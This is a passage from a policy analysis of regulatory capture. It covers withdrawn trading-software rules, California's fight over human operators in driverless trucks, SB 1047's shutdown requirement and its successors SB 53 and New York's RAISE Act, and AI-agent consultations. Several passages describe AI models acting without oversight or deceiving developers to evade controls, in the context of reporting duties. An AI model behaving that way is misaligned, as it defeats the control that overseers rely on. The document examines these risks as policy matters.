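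Opponents also argued that existing law was sufficient. Advisers already owe their clients a duty of loyalty, and since 2020 brokers have had to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. But under those duties firms can deal with many conflicts by disclosing them, which the SEC thought was inadequate. Better Markets supported the proposal, as it had supported Regulation AT.

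The legal objection grew stronger while the proposal was pending. In June 2024 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's rules for private fund advisers, in a case brought by MFA and other associations. The court held that one of the powers the agency had relied on could be used only to protect retail customers. The SEC had cited the same power for the part of its software proposal covering advisers, including those with no retail customers. The agency was by then planning to publish a revised proposal, but it had not done so when the presidency changed in January 2025.

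On 12 June 2025 the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. It said that it did not intend to adopt them and would issue a new proposal if it decided to act, but did not discuss the merits of any of them. Two of the commissioners then in office, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had voted against the software proposal in 2023.

### Testing the two withdrawals for capture

The CFTC's stated public purpose was to reduce the risks of automated trading and make it more transparent, and the SEC's was to stop firms from using software to put their own interests ahead of investors'. These purposes can serve as benchmarks. Both withdrawals moved policy toward what industry had asked for.

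Whether the CFTC's decision hurt the public depends on the provision. Dropping routine access to source code may have done little harm, since the agency can still issue a subpoena and logs may be more useful. Dropping the requirements for a kill function and testing is harder to defend. The agency said firms already had such controls, but if that was true, the rule would have cost those firms little and mainly affected firms without them. But futures markets withstood the extreme volatility of early 2020 without the rule, which is some evidence that existing controls were adequate.

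Industry lobbying plausibly caused much of the change at the CFTC. The agency called some of the comments persuasive when it narrowed the proposal in 2016, and several of its changes match the associations' letter. Industry's part in the final withdrawal is less certain. The agency credited the comments again in its 2020 notice, but Giancarlo had opposed the source-code provision as a commissioner in 2016, and the later majority firmly preferred lighter rules. The agency could have withdrawn the proposal even if firms had sent no comments after the election. The withdrawal could reasonably be considered a case of what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, but there is too little evidence that it harmed the public to establish this.

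The case for capture is weaker at the SEC. Investors lost a potential protection, but the proposal was so broad that a sensible regulator would have rewritten it, and the agency had planned to. Industry associations asked for withdrawal and got it, and their lawsuit had damaged the proposal's legal basis. But a new majority withdrew 14 proposals in one notice, so the letters about any one of them are weak evidence of why it was dropped. The CFTC's commissioners published their reasons for and against withdrawal, which outsiders can check against the letters. The SEC's notice gives no reason for dropping this proposal instead of narrowing it.

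## Human operators in driverless trucks and taxis

Companies that build driverless trucks are opposed by the Teamsters, a union with many truck drivers among its members. The union is a much stronger opponent than the few campaign groups that faced the trading firms over Regulation AT. In 2023 and 2024 California's legislature passed two union-backed bills that would have required a trained person on board every heavy autonomous truck, but Governor Newsom vetoed both. In April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allowed these trucks on public roads under rules that let companies remove the person after enough testing.

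### What the bills required

The first bill, AB 316, barred autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more from public roads unless a "human safety operator" was physically present. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 316* (2023), an analysis for legislators, defines the operator as someone trained to operate and shut off the vehicle who also meets every state and federal qualification for driving it.

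That requirement would have removed most of the financial reason for automating. Research cited in the analysis put labour at roughly 40% of the cost of trucking. Federal law also limits a truck driver to 11 hours of driving before a ten-hour rest, while a driverless truck could keep going. A truck with an operator on board would save no wages, and it would probably have to stop when the operator's hours ran out.

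AB 2286, the second bill, added a way to revisit the requirement. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2286* (2024), the DMV would have reported by 2030, or five years after testing began, on how the trucks affected safety and employment. The legislature would then have held a hearing. The DMV could have licensed trucks without operators at least a year later, and only if the legislature and the governor expressly agreed.

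AB 316 passed the Assembly 69 to 4 and the Senate 36 to 2, according to Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*. AB 2286 passed the Assembly 70 to 1. Overriding a veto takes 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, so the legislature had enough votes, but it has not overridden a governor in more than forty years. Members who expected a veto could vote for the bills to please the unions at little risk, so the totals may overstate how many wanted the bills to become law.

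### Unions against vehicle companies

Unlike federal lobbying reports, California's committee analyses list who supports and opposes each bill. AB 2286 had 16 registered supporters in April 2024, 13 of them unions or other workers' associations. The others were San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the League of California Cities and a neighbourhood group. The 41 opponents included the truck developers Aurora and Kodiak, as well as Tesla, Uber, Daimler, Volvo, CalChamber and the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association. They also included a florist, a lumber yard and the World Blind Union. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had opposed AB 316 but was not listed against AB 2286. It had suspended its trucking programme in July 2023.

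The lists show which side each group took but not how hard it lobbied. California's lobbying filings don't show this either, because they report which bills an organisation lobbied on and its total payments, but not how much it spent on each bill.

*California driverless truck ban heads to state Senate* (Cannon, 2023) reported that the industry association called AB 316 "a preemptive technology ban". But DMV regulations already kept heavy autonomous vehicles off California's roads even with a driver on board, so the bill prohibited less than the rules then in force. It would have stopped the DMV from fully lifting that ban. Companies normally test with safety drivers, and the committee saw that the real disagreement was over whether the legislature should trust the DMV to decide when a truck no longer needs a safety driver.

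### Two vetoes

The Office of the Governor's *AB 316 Veto Message* (2023) justified Newsom's veto by saying that the DMV continuously monitored autonomous vehicles and could suspend or revoke permits. Ten days after the veto, a driverless taxi run by Cruise drove over a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another vehicle had struck. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit more than 20 days after the crash, when it discovered that Cruise had not initially shown it the whole video. The DMV had depended on the company it regulated for the facts, which is the weakness Laffont and Tirole described.

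The veto did not surprise observers, according to StateScoop, because one of the governor's top business officials had publicly opposed the bill. Newsom promised draft rules for trucks in "the coming months", but the DMV took almost a year to announce them. Heavy Duty Trucking noted that the announcement came one day after the legislature passed AB 2286. Newsom cited the draft rules when he vetoed that bill four weeks later. In his second veto message, quoted by Land Line, he wrote that the draft proposed "strict guidelines", including restricting the trucks to roads with speed limits of 50 miles per hour or higher. He also wrote that California was the only state actively prohibiting these trucks.

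The timing of the DMV's draft gave Newsom an alternative to cite, as the privacy agency's rules did when he vetoed SB 7, the bill on automated dismissals. This does not prove that the DMV chose the timing for that purpose. The Teamsters' president said the plan would "only serve to enrich the governor's friends in Big Tech", but offered no evidence of a deal.

### How the department's rules changed

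The DMV had dropped the 50 mph limit by April 2025, when it formally proposed rules that would bar heavy trucks only from local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains the changes made after that proposal, so it does not identify who wanted the earlier one. The governor had used the 50 mph safeguard to justify a veto, but it was removed without a public explanation.

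The later changes are much better documented.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final rules, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Roads closed to heavy trucks | Below 50 mph (2024); local roads of 25 mph or less (2025) | Local roads of 25 mph or less, unless on a direct route between sites such as depots |
| Routes | Companies list every route | No list |
| Takeovers by a test driver | Report all of them | Report those caused by a system failure |
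| Remote assistants, who advise a vehicle from a distance | Individual permits | Training and company records |
| Help for stranded vehicles in commercial service | State response times, staff numbers and locations | No such details |
| Minimum testing for heavy trucks | 500,000 miles | 500,000 miles at each of two stages |

The DMV says it dropped the reports on takeovers in response to industry comments. It agreed that many takeovers are routine or precautionary and reveal little about safety. That is true, but takeovers are also the most direct evidence of how often a truck needs its driver. If a test driver brakes because the truck is slow to react to a merging car, and the company decides that nothing malfunctioned, the takeover may never appear in a report. AB 2286 would have made companies report such events for heavy vehicles.

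When nobody is in the cab, the main human safeguard is a person in a control room, who may look after many vehicles. Waymo asked the DMV not to require written details of staffing and response times, which it called changeable and commercially sensitive. The DMV dropped the requirement, though it can still request the details after an incident. Companies must still answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.

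The DMV refused other requests. It kept the 25 mph limit, which Aurora, Daimler and the delivery company Gatik opposed. Companies disagreed about the mileage requirement. Aurora argued that mileage is a poor measure of safety, while Knight-Swift, a large conventional trucking company, thought 500,000 miles too few and wanted no driverless testing with refrigerated food or flatbed loads. The DMV rejected both views on mileage, so it did not simply adopt the industry's position.

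Access was still lopsided. Of the 30 people who spoke at the DMV's hearing in June 2025, 28 represented companies or business groups, one a county transport authority and one taxi drivers. The Teamsters sent written comments. Earl Adams Jr., a former deputy head of the federal truck-safety agency, spoke for Plus AI, which develops self-driving truck software. Trucking Dive later identified him as a former official when it quoted him on how close the state was to a final rule.

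### The lawsuit over the final rules

The rules took effect on 28 April 2026. Companies must test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to operate commercially (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Aurora and Kodiak received the first truck permits in August. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that a safety driver must stay behind the wheel, so for now these trucks carry the kind of human operator the vetoed bills would have required. But up to 400,000 of the required test miles can come from comparable roads in other states. A company with a long record in Texas might need only 100,000 miles in California, which ten busy trucks could cover in under two months.

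On 5 August the Teamsters sued to have the rules repealed. Teamsters California (2026) argues that the DMV avoided a full economic study by treating the rules as a minor update with costs or benefits below $50 million in the first year, and by claiming they would not eliminate any jobs.

The job figure may be right for the first year, since every company has to start with safety drivers, but it is not credible for long after that. Even a study released by the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which opposed AB 316, estimated that full adoption could eventually put about 461,000 long-distance driving jobs at risk, though it expected layoffs to be slow and many drivers to move to shorter routes. The $50 million limit is also questionable, because Waymo told the DMV that the April 2025 draft would cost it tens of millions of dollars over two years. The DMV later removed several of the duties behind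 that estimate, but Waymo is only one of the companies affected.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the union's approach obstructionist in *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026). The dispute will continue after Newsom leaves office in January 2027. As a candidate for governor, Xavier Becerra promised to reverse the truck rules.

### What the safety evidence covers

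Both sides have relied on evidence that does not settle the question. The industry often cites a federal finding that human error causes 94% of crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, estimated that automated vehicles would avoid only about a third of those crashes by perceiving better than human drivers and not becoming incapacitated. Avoiding the rest would require companies to program the vehicles to put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

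Supporters of the bills pointed to San Francisco, where city officials documented 92 incidents with driverless vehicles over seven months. According to the city's list, the vehicles blocked streets and emergency crews. The list is not enough to tell whether they were more dangerous than vehicles with human drivers, because it omits the miles driven and a count of similar incidents involving human drivers.

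The committee's own analyses wrongly describe the death rate in crashes involving large trucks and buses, 0.177 per 100 million miles, as higher than the rate for all vehicles, 1.34. The first figure also divides by the miles that all vehicles drove, so it shows only that trucks and buses were involved in about 13% of road deaths. A comparison of danger per mile would need the trucks' own mileage.

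The evidence for taxis is now much better. In 2025 Waymo's researchers compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimated rates for human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. They found about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The company has an interest in the result, but the difference is large and the comparison group is sensible. The sample was too small to measure deaths alone, since American drivers average roughly one death per 100 million miles.

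These results do not transfer to trucks. The study covered cars on city streets, while a loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, takes much longer to stop and spends most of its time at highway speed. Truck companies have also driven far fewer miles without anyone at the wheel. Aurora began driverless deliveries in Texas in May 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, the truck's manufacturer, though Aurora said safety did not require one.

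California's minimum of 500,000 test miles is also too low to show reliably whether a driverless truck is as safe as a human driver. American drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, according to figures in the committee's analyses, or 0.39 per 500,000 miles. If injuries occur independently, a truck as safe as the average driver would have a 68% chance of finishing the test without injuring anyone, and a truck twice as dangerous would have a 46% chance. The DMV cited a similar problem when it rejected Waymo's proposal to compare companies' crashes with those of human drivers, replying that small fleets cannot produce statistically significant data. It relies instead on each company's safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe, and on reports of failures and hard braking.

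It is also uncertain how much an operator would help. Both analyses mention that an autonomous vehicle killed someone in Tempe, Arizona. That car, an Uber test vehicle, had a safety operator on board, but federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. On the other hand, a person in the Cruise taxi might have realised that someone was lying under it. Operators can also handle tasks that do not require constant attention, such as putting out a fire or talking to the police. The case for an operator is stronger for those tasks than for taking over at high speed.

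### Boston, New York and Congress

Similar disputes have spread to taxis. In 2025 members of Boston's city council proposed an ordinance to require a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles and a study of the vehicles' effects before any commercial service. The Teamsters supported it and Waymo opposed it. New York already required a driver, and when New York City let Waymo test up to eight cars that August, each had a trained employee behind the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to allow limited commercial service outside the city. Taxi and transport unions fought the plan, and she withdrew it in February, saying that it lacked support in the legislature. Delay helped the unions in New York because the companies needed a new law there, whereas in California an agency could act without the legislature.

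Federal law could override these state and local choices. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, which Representative Vince Fong of California introduced in July 2025, would let highly automated trucks cross state lines with nobody on board. That would leave states little room to require human operators on long-distance freight trucks.

Some older federal rules implicitly require a person in the truck. A driver who stops on a highway must set out warning triangles or flares within ten minutes, which a truck with no one aboard cannot do. In 2023 Aurora and Waymo applied to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The federal truck-safety agency refused in December 2024, and Aurora sued. In October 2025, under a new administration, the agency granted a temporary waiver.

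### Is the operator rule itself special-interest regulation?

The Teamsters and their allies fit Stigler's description of a group that seeks regulation for its own benefit. Beam (2023) reported in *California explores allowing self-driving semitrucks despite stiff opposition* that unions wanted a law they said would protect their jobs. The text of AB 2286 supports that reading. Under the bill, the human operator had to be a qualified driver, and the review of the operator requirement had to consider employment as well as safety. Even if trucks had proved safer without operators, the legislature could have kept the requirement to preserve jobs.

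But a union's or company's interest in a rule does not make the rule bad. In fatal crashes involving large trucks, 83% of the people killed were outside the truck, so other road users have a strong claim to caution. Cities, which had no drivers' jobs to protect, also supported the bill. Preserving jobs can be a legitimate public aim if voters choose it, although putting an operator in every truck is an expensive way to do it. A better bill would have ended the operator requirement once trucks met a stated safety standard, and dealt with lost wages separately.

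The theory that a few companies with large stakes defeat a scattered public does not fully fit this case. The unions and the companies were both organised, and the public had an interest in both cheaper freight and safe roads. The unions won in the legislature, where members answer to local voters, while the companies won with the governor and the DMV. Culpepper's theory explains only part of this, because business obtained two vetoes even though driverless trucks were a prominent issue.

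One possible definition of the public interest in Carpenter's test is the repeated decisions of democratic majorities, and California comes closer to meeting that definition than the other cases. The legislature voted in two successive years to require a human operator. But the governor who disagreed was also elected, and the law that gave the DMV its powers makes vehicle safety the only standard. Policy moved toward the industry's position, from a complete ban to a path to driverless operation. Nobody can yet say whether this change reduced safety, because there is no evidence on trucks.

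Industry action plausibly caused several of the changes after April 2025, which the DMV attributes to comments. The evidence is weaker for the vetoes, because the governor had his own economic reasons, though companies had openly asked for them. It is weaker still for the loss of the 50 mph limit. The loss of the takeover reports most resembles capture, because those reports would have helped outsiders judge when a truck can do without its driver, and the companies that want to remove the driver asked the DMV to drop them.

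## California's shutdown requirement for large AI models

Governor Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in September 2024, the same month he vetoed the second truck bill. The bill, by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down. California and New York have since passed other laws on such models, and neither requires a shutdown capability. Yet most of the companies that fought SB 1047 wrote far more about liability, or about keeping states from regulating AI, than about the shutdown requirement.

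### Which models, and which copies

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million of computing power. It also covered models made by training a covered model further ("fine-tuning"), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the bill's targets as models so advanced that none were yet known to exist.

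Before training such a model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training, as well as the model and any derivatives, including unmodified copies, that the developer controlled. Suppose a company trains a $150 million model, runs it in its own data centres and publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A thousand other organisations download the weights and run their own copies. The company had to be able to stop its own service, but not those copies. Developers could therefore publish their models and still comply, but the requirement provided no way to stop a copy that someone else was running.

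The developer would normally have decided when to use the switch. It would have had to describe the conditions for a shutdown in a written safety plan and consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Knight Capital had no procedure for disconnecting its faulty trading program, so this planning requirement may have been as useful as the switch. But the bill set no time limit beyond "promptly" and did not expressly require anyone to practise a shutdown. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

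Companies that rent out large computing clusters also had to be able to shut down the computing resources a customer was using to train or run models.

Other parts of the bill also dealt with autonomy. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties or $500 million of damage caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, through conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. Developers had 72 hours to report an incident in which a model acted without a user's request and so increased the risk of a critical harm. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation.

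### What changed in the drafts

The committee's June summary of "full shutdown" applied the words "controlled by a developer" only to derivative models. On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the shutdown duty therefore applied to every original covered model, whether or not the developer controlled it. The final text applied the words to original models too. This was hardly a concession, because Wiener had already said that the duty covered only models the developer controlled, and the committee had assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch".

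The duty became broader in two other respects. Early drafts exempted a developer from the shutdown requirement if it could show in advance that its model would not have hazardous capabilities. In March, trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model before training it. The committee's June amendments removed the exemption, so the requirement applied to every covered model. The duty on cluster operators also grew. The June summary mentions only resources used to train a covered model, while the final text includes resources used to run one.

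The amendments of August 2024 mostly concerned enforcement, and many of them match what Anthropic (2024) had requested on 23 July.

| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator | Done, though another agency took over some of its powers |
| Remove references to perjury | Done |
| Let the quality of a safety plan count when a court judges whether the developer took reasonable care | Done |
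| No enforcement before harm, except over a missing plan, dishonesty or imminent catastrophe | Partly done: most penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could seek court orders earlier |
| Treat fine-tuning as a new model only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Refused |
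| Drop the section on cloud customers | Refused |

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Ari Kagan, a start-up founder, told CalMatters (2024) that losing the Frontier Model Division weakened the bill, but he still supported it.

Anthropic did not ask lawmakers to remove the developer's shutdown duty. But it wanted to delete the section on cloud customers because that section duplicated federal identity checks, and the same section contained the shutdown duty for cluster operators. Under Anthropic's enforcement proposal, if a developer had published a plan but built no working shutdown switch, the state could have done little until a catastrophe was imminent, unless the plan promised a switch.

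### Objections to the switch, to liability and to state law

In its letter of 21 August opposing the bill, OpenAI (2024) argued that risks such as biological weapons are matters of national security for the federal government, and that a patchwork of state laws would drive engineers and companies out of California. It did not mention the shutdown switch, the audits or the liability rules. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to giving a state board and the attorney general responsibility for safety plans, though this objection was about who would regulate rather than what the rules required.

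Meta's main concern was liability. *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024) reports a June letter in which Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill would discourage developers from publishing their models by making them answerable for scenarios they could not prevent. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes the letter's objection to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". SIIA and CTA (2024), two technology associations, also objected to the missing standards when they asked for a veto. Google warned lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the least favourable places in the world to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

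The trade associations attacked the shutdown duty, but their reasons changed. In March they argued that it would keep developers from publishing their models. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, from the AI Alliance, a group launched by IBM and Meta, explained that a developer no longer controls a model once a third party has downloaded it. This was a good objection to a duty covering every copy, but it did not apply to the final text. In late August the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) still listed "kill switch requirements" among the bill's faults, now together with the identity checks on cloud customers. It argued that these duties would violate customers' privacy and security and drive them to foreign providers. The privacy objection fits the collection of customers' payment details and internet addresses, but not the ability to stop their computers.

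Andreessen Horowitz argued more persuasively that hackers could exploit a kill switch much as they exploit a backdoor in encryption. However, the operator of a model in a data centre can normally stop the servers already, and that ability can serve as the switch without any code inside the model. An intruder who gained that control could still interrupt a service that hospitals or banks depend on, so a company would have to protect it well, and the bill required cybersecurity measures. The firm also claimed that every model would need a switch, because a developer cannot know before training whether the bill will cover its model. This is unconvincing because the bill relied on the developer's own reasonable estimate of the cost at the start of training, and a company planning to spend $100 million would usually have a budget.

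Some critics had no AI business to protect. EFF (2024), a digital rights group, feared in March that vague powers to demand a shutdown would let officials control models with legal uses. The June version of the bill explicitly let a court order shutdown or deletion. The final version mentioned only injunctions in general. This reduced the problem, but a judge could presumably still order a shutdown. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which back open-source software, supported the bill's goals but asked Wiener to change it to avoid harming the open-source community.

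### The reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) begins by praising an industry that includes 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He mainly objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes him as saying this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

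CalChamber had made both arguments. In March its coalition objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of high-risk applications, and the August alert criticised the bill for "equating model size to risk". But Newsom rejected OpenAI's central claim, writing that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress failed to act. He also raised no objection to the shutdown duty.

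Newsom's argument about model size is also an odd reason for a veto. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is a bill that covers more models, and companies would have fought that bill harder.

Members of Congress from California also lobbied against the bill. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She and several colleagues then urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. In a second letter, after the August amendments, they acknowledged improvements but still saw "substantial problems" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Former Speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and CalChamber repeated her remark in its alert.

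### What survived in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts for recommendations, and Senator Scott Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their report. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. According to Wiener's office, the law requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety plans and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite much of it.

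| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | RAISE Act after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Required of developers and cluster operators | None | None |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Largest penalty for a developer | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
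| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

For a model trained with $300 million of computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $30 million, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would also have let the state penalise a developer for failing to take reasonable care, whereas SB 53 mainly penalises developers for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow their own plans.

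SB 53 addresses loss of control only through disclosure, and does not require a developer to show that it could stop a model. A developer must report losing control of a model if someone is killed or injured as a result. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to evade controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Wiener never included a shutdown requirement in SB 53, so companies had no need to lobby for its removal. An earlier version included independent audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers dropped them in the bill's last weeks. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they also removed a requirement that developers publish risk assessments of models used only inside the company, and the state receives confidential summaries instead. At that stage, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet opposed the bill unless lawmakers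 amended it, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. The committee's list of positions does not show which of these groups, if any, obtained the changes.

Anthropic's influence is easier to trace. In July 2024, it proposed that developers publish safety plans of their own design, that the state punish dishonesty about those plans, and that a developer share liability if its poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. SB 53 resembles the first two parts of the proposal but omits the third, which Anthropic had called the core. The law's 15-day deadline is also the one Anthropic requested. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025 but said it would have preferred federal rules (Anthropic, 2025). On liability, however, the law is closer to what Meta and the trade associations wanted.

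The New York bill never included a shutdown duty either. The version the legislature passed barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047's percentages would have produced the same amounts for a $100 million model. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the penalties by 90%. Hochul said that following California's law would create a common standard, and OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. New York governors negotiate such rewrites privately with legislative leaders, so outsiders cannot compare the text with public comments and a statement of reasons, as they could for California's privacy rules.

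### From state bills to federal preemption

OpenAI argued against SB 1047 on the grounds that states should leave frontier AI to the federal government. This argument soon became a campaign to stop states from regulating it. In March 2025, the company asked the White House to exempt AI developers from state rules if they voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the moratorium.

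On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted with the majority after a compromise on a shorter version collapsed. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill.

President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order on 11 December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so Trump also ordered officials to draft a federal statute. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override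 state laws that place undue burdens on AI.

Supporting a single federal rule doesn't necessarily mean opposing state rules. Wiener told reporters that he too would have preferred a federal law and probably would not have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had passed one. Attempts in Congress to impose a moratorium on state rules failed in 2025. A moratorium without federal safeguards to replace the state ones would have left the public with less protection and the companies with fewer duties, which comes close to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

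Opponents of state rules also campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. In November 2025 Leading the Future, the super PAC that supports lighter regulation, named him as its first target. Its affiliate's advertisements attacked him mainly over his former job at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration authorities, rather than over AI safety. A group that Anthropic funds spent money to support him. Because the attacks concerned immigration, the June 2026 primary results are poor evidence of what people in the district thought of the RAISE Act. The campaign may matter more to other state legislators, who now know that sponsoring such a bill can lead to well-funded opposition in their next election.

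### Do safety rules protect the leading laboratories?

Opponents of SB 1047 often claimed it would help the biggest companies. Andreessen Horowitz argued that large firms have "armies of lawyers" for compliance while start-ups must hire expensive outside counsel. The Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* said the largest companies would gain an unfair advantage. This is Stigler's theory, and its predictions can be checked against the letters. If the leading laboratories wanted protection from newcomers, they should have supported the bill, asked that it cover smaller developers, and welcomed an agency with power over who may train a model.

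OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic, the only one of the four that came close to supporting it, wrote that the thresholds would affect large laboratories "while largely exempting smaller players". It asked lawmakers to drop the proposed regulator, to let the state raise the thresholds later, and to exempt most companies that fine-tune other developers' models. Each of these changes would have made the bill a weaker barrier to entry.

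The charge is partly true for companies at the threshold. If plans, audits and reports cost $5 million a year, that would equal 0.5% of the cost of a $1 billion model and 5% of the cost of a $100 million one, while a developer that spent $90 million would pay nothing. The burden would have been heaviest for a company just large enough to start competing with the leaders. Andreessen Horowitz went further, saying that even early-stage start-ups routinely spend more than $100 million on training. Its evidence was that many had raised that much from investors, which doesn't show that they spent it on computing power for one model.

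The theory is harder to dismiss in a subtler form, in which a company supports a rule it already follows in order to impose costs on competitors that don't. Anthropic told Newsom that it, Google and OpenAI already had safety plans like those in the bill, and that some other companies did not. Meta published the weights of its models, so it had more reason to worry about liability for other people's modifications. Anthropic's letters don't rule out this motive. But Google and OpenAI would have had the same advantage, and they still opposed the bill.

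The companies' later behaviour suggests that regulation benefits them in a different way. SB 53 and the rewritten RAISE Act add little cost because they largely require what the leading laboratories were already doing, and they give lawmakers a reason not to pass anything stricter. A company could support such laws without wanting to exclude newcomers, who are mostly exempt because the main duties apply only to large developers.

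### How much the public lost

SB 1047's findings provide a benchmark for the first part of Carpenter's test. The legislature wanted California to avoid the most severe risks of AI, including those that could arise if AI were "not properly subject to human controls". Policy then moved toward the industry's position, from a bill that required a shutdown switch and audits and carried substantial penalties to a law based on disclosure.

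The shutdown duty itself may be a small part of that loss, because companies can already stop the models on their own servers. The public lost more from the removal of the written conditions for using the switch, the yearly audit and the duty on cluster operators, because those would have shown whether someone was ready to act. Because SB 53 still protects people better than no law at all, any capture here would be weak by Carpenter and Moss's standard, unless one treats a vetoed bill as the baseline.

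Industry most clearly caused the August 2024 changes, since Anthropic requested several of them in writing a month earlier and later said that lawmakers had adopted many of its amendments. Whether those changes harmed the public is debatable, because a new regulator could easily have required the wrong tests in a field with no settled methods. Industry is also a plausible cause of the veto, but so are members of Congress and Newsom's own interest in the state's largest industry.

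The lack of a shutdown requirement in the later laws is the hardest change to explain. Wiener had seen a bill with that requirement vetoed, and Bores wrote his bill after the veto. If they left the requirement out to avoid a veto, the 2024 lobbying shaped the 2025 laws without any company having to repeat its request, and comparing drafts of the later bills would not reveal that influence.

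## AI agents: what firms have asked for and what capture theory predicts

Trade associations that opposed California's laws on large AI models have been more willing to endorse limits on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little human direction. In March, TechNet (2026), which represents technology executives, recommended kill switches for agents. But it was advising a federal agency that writes voluntary guidance, so TechNet's members would not have to follow any guidance that resulted.

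### Consultations and rules by December 2026

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) concerned agents that make lasting changes outside the system itself, such as deleting a customer's files. NIST asked about human approval of consequential actions, limits on an agent's access, monitoring, and ways to undo what an agent has done. It did not ask who should pay for harm or whether any safeguard should be compulsory. When NIST announced the consultation in January, it said the answers would inform voluntary guidelines. The requests for voluntary guidance that arrived in March therefore cannot have caused that choice, though firms may have made the same case to officials earlier.

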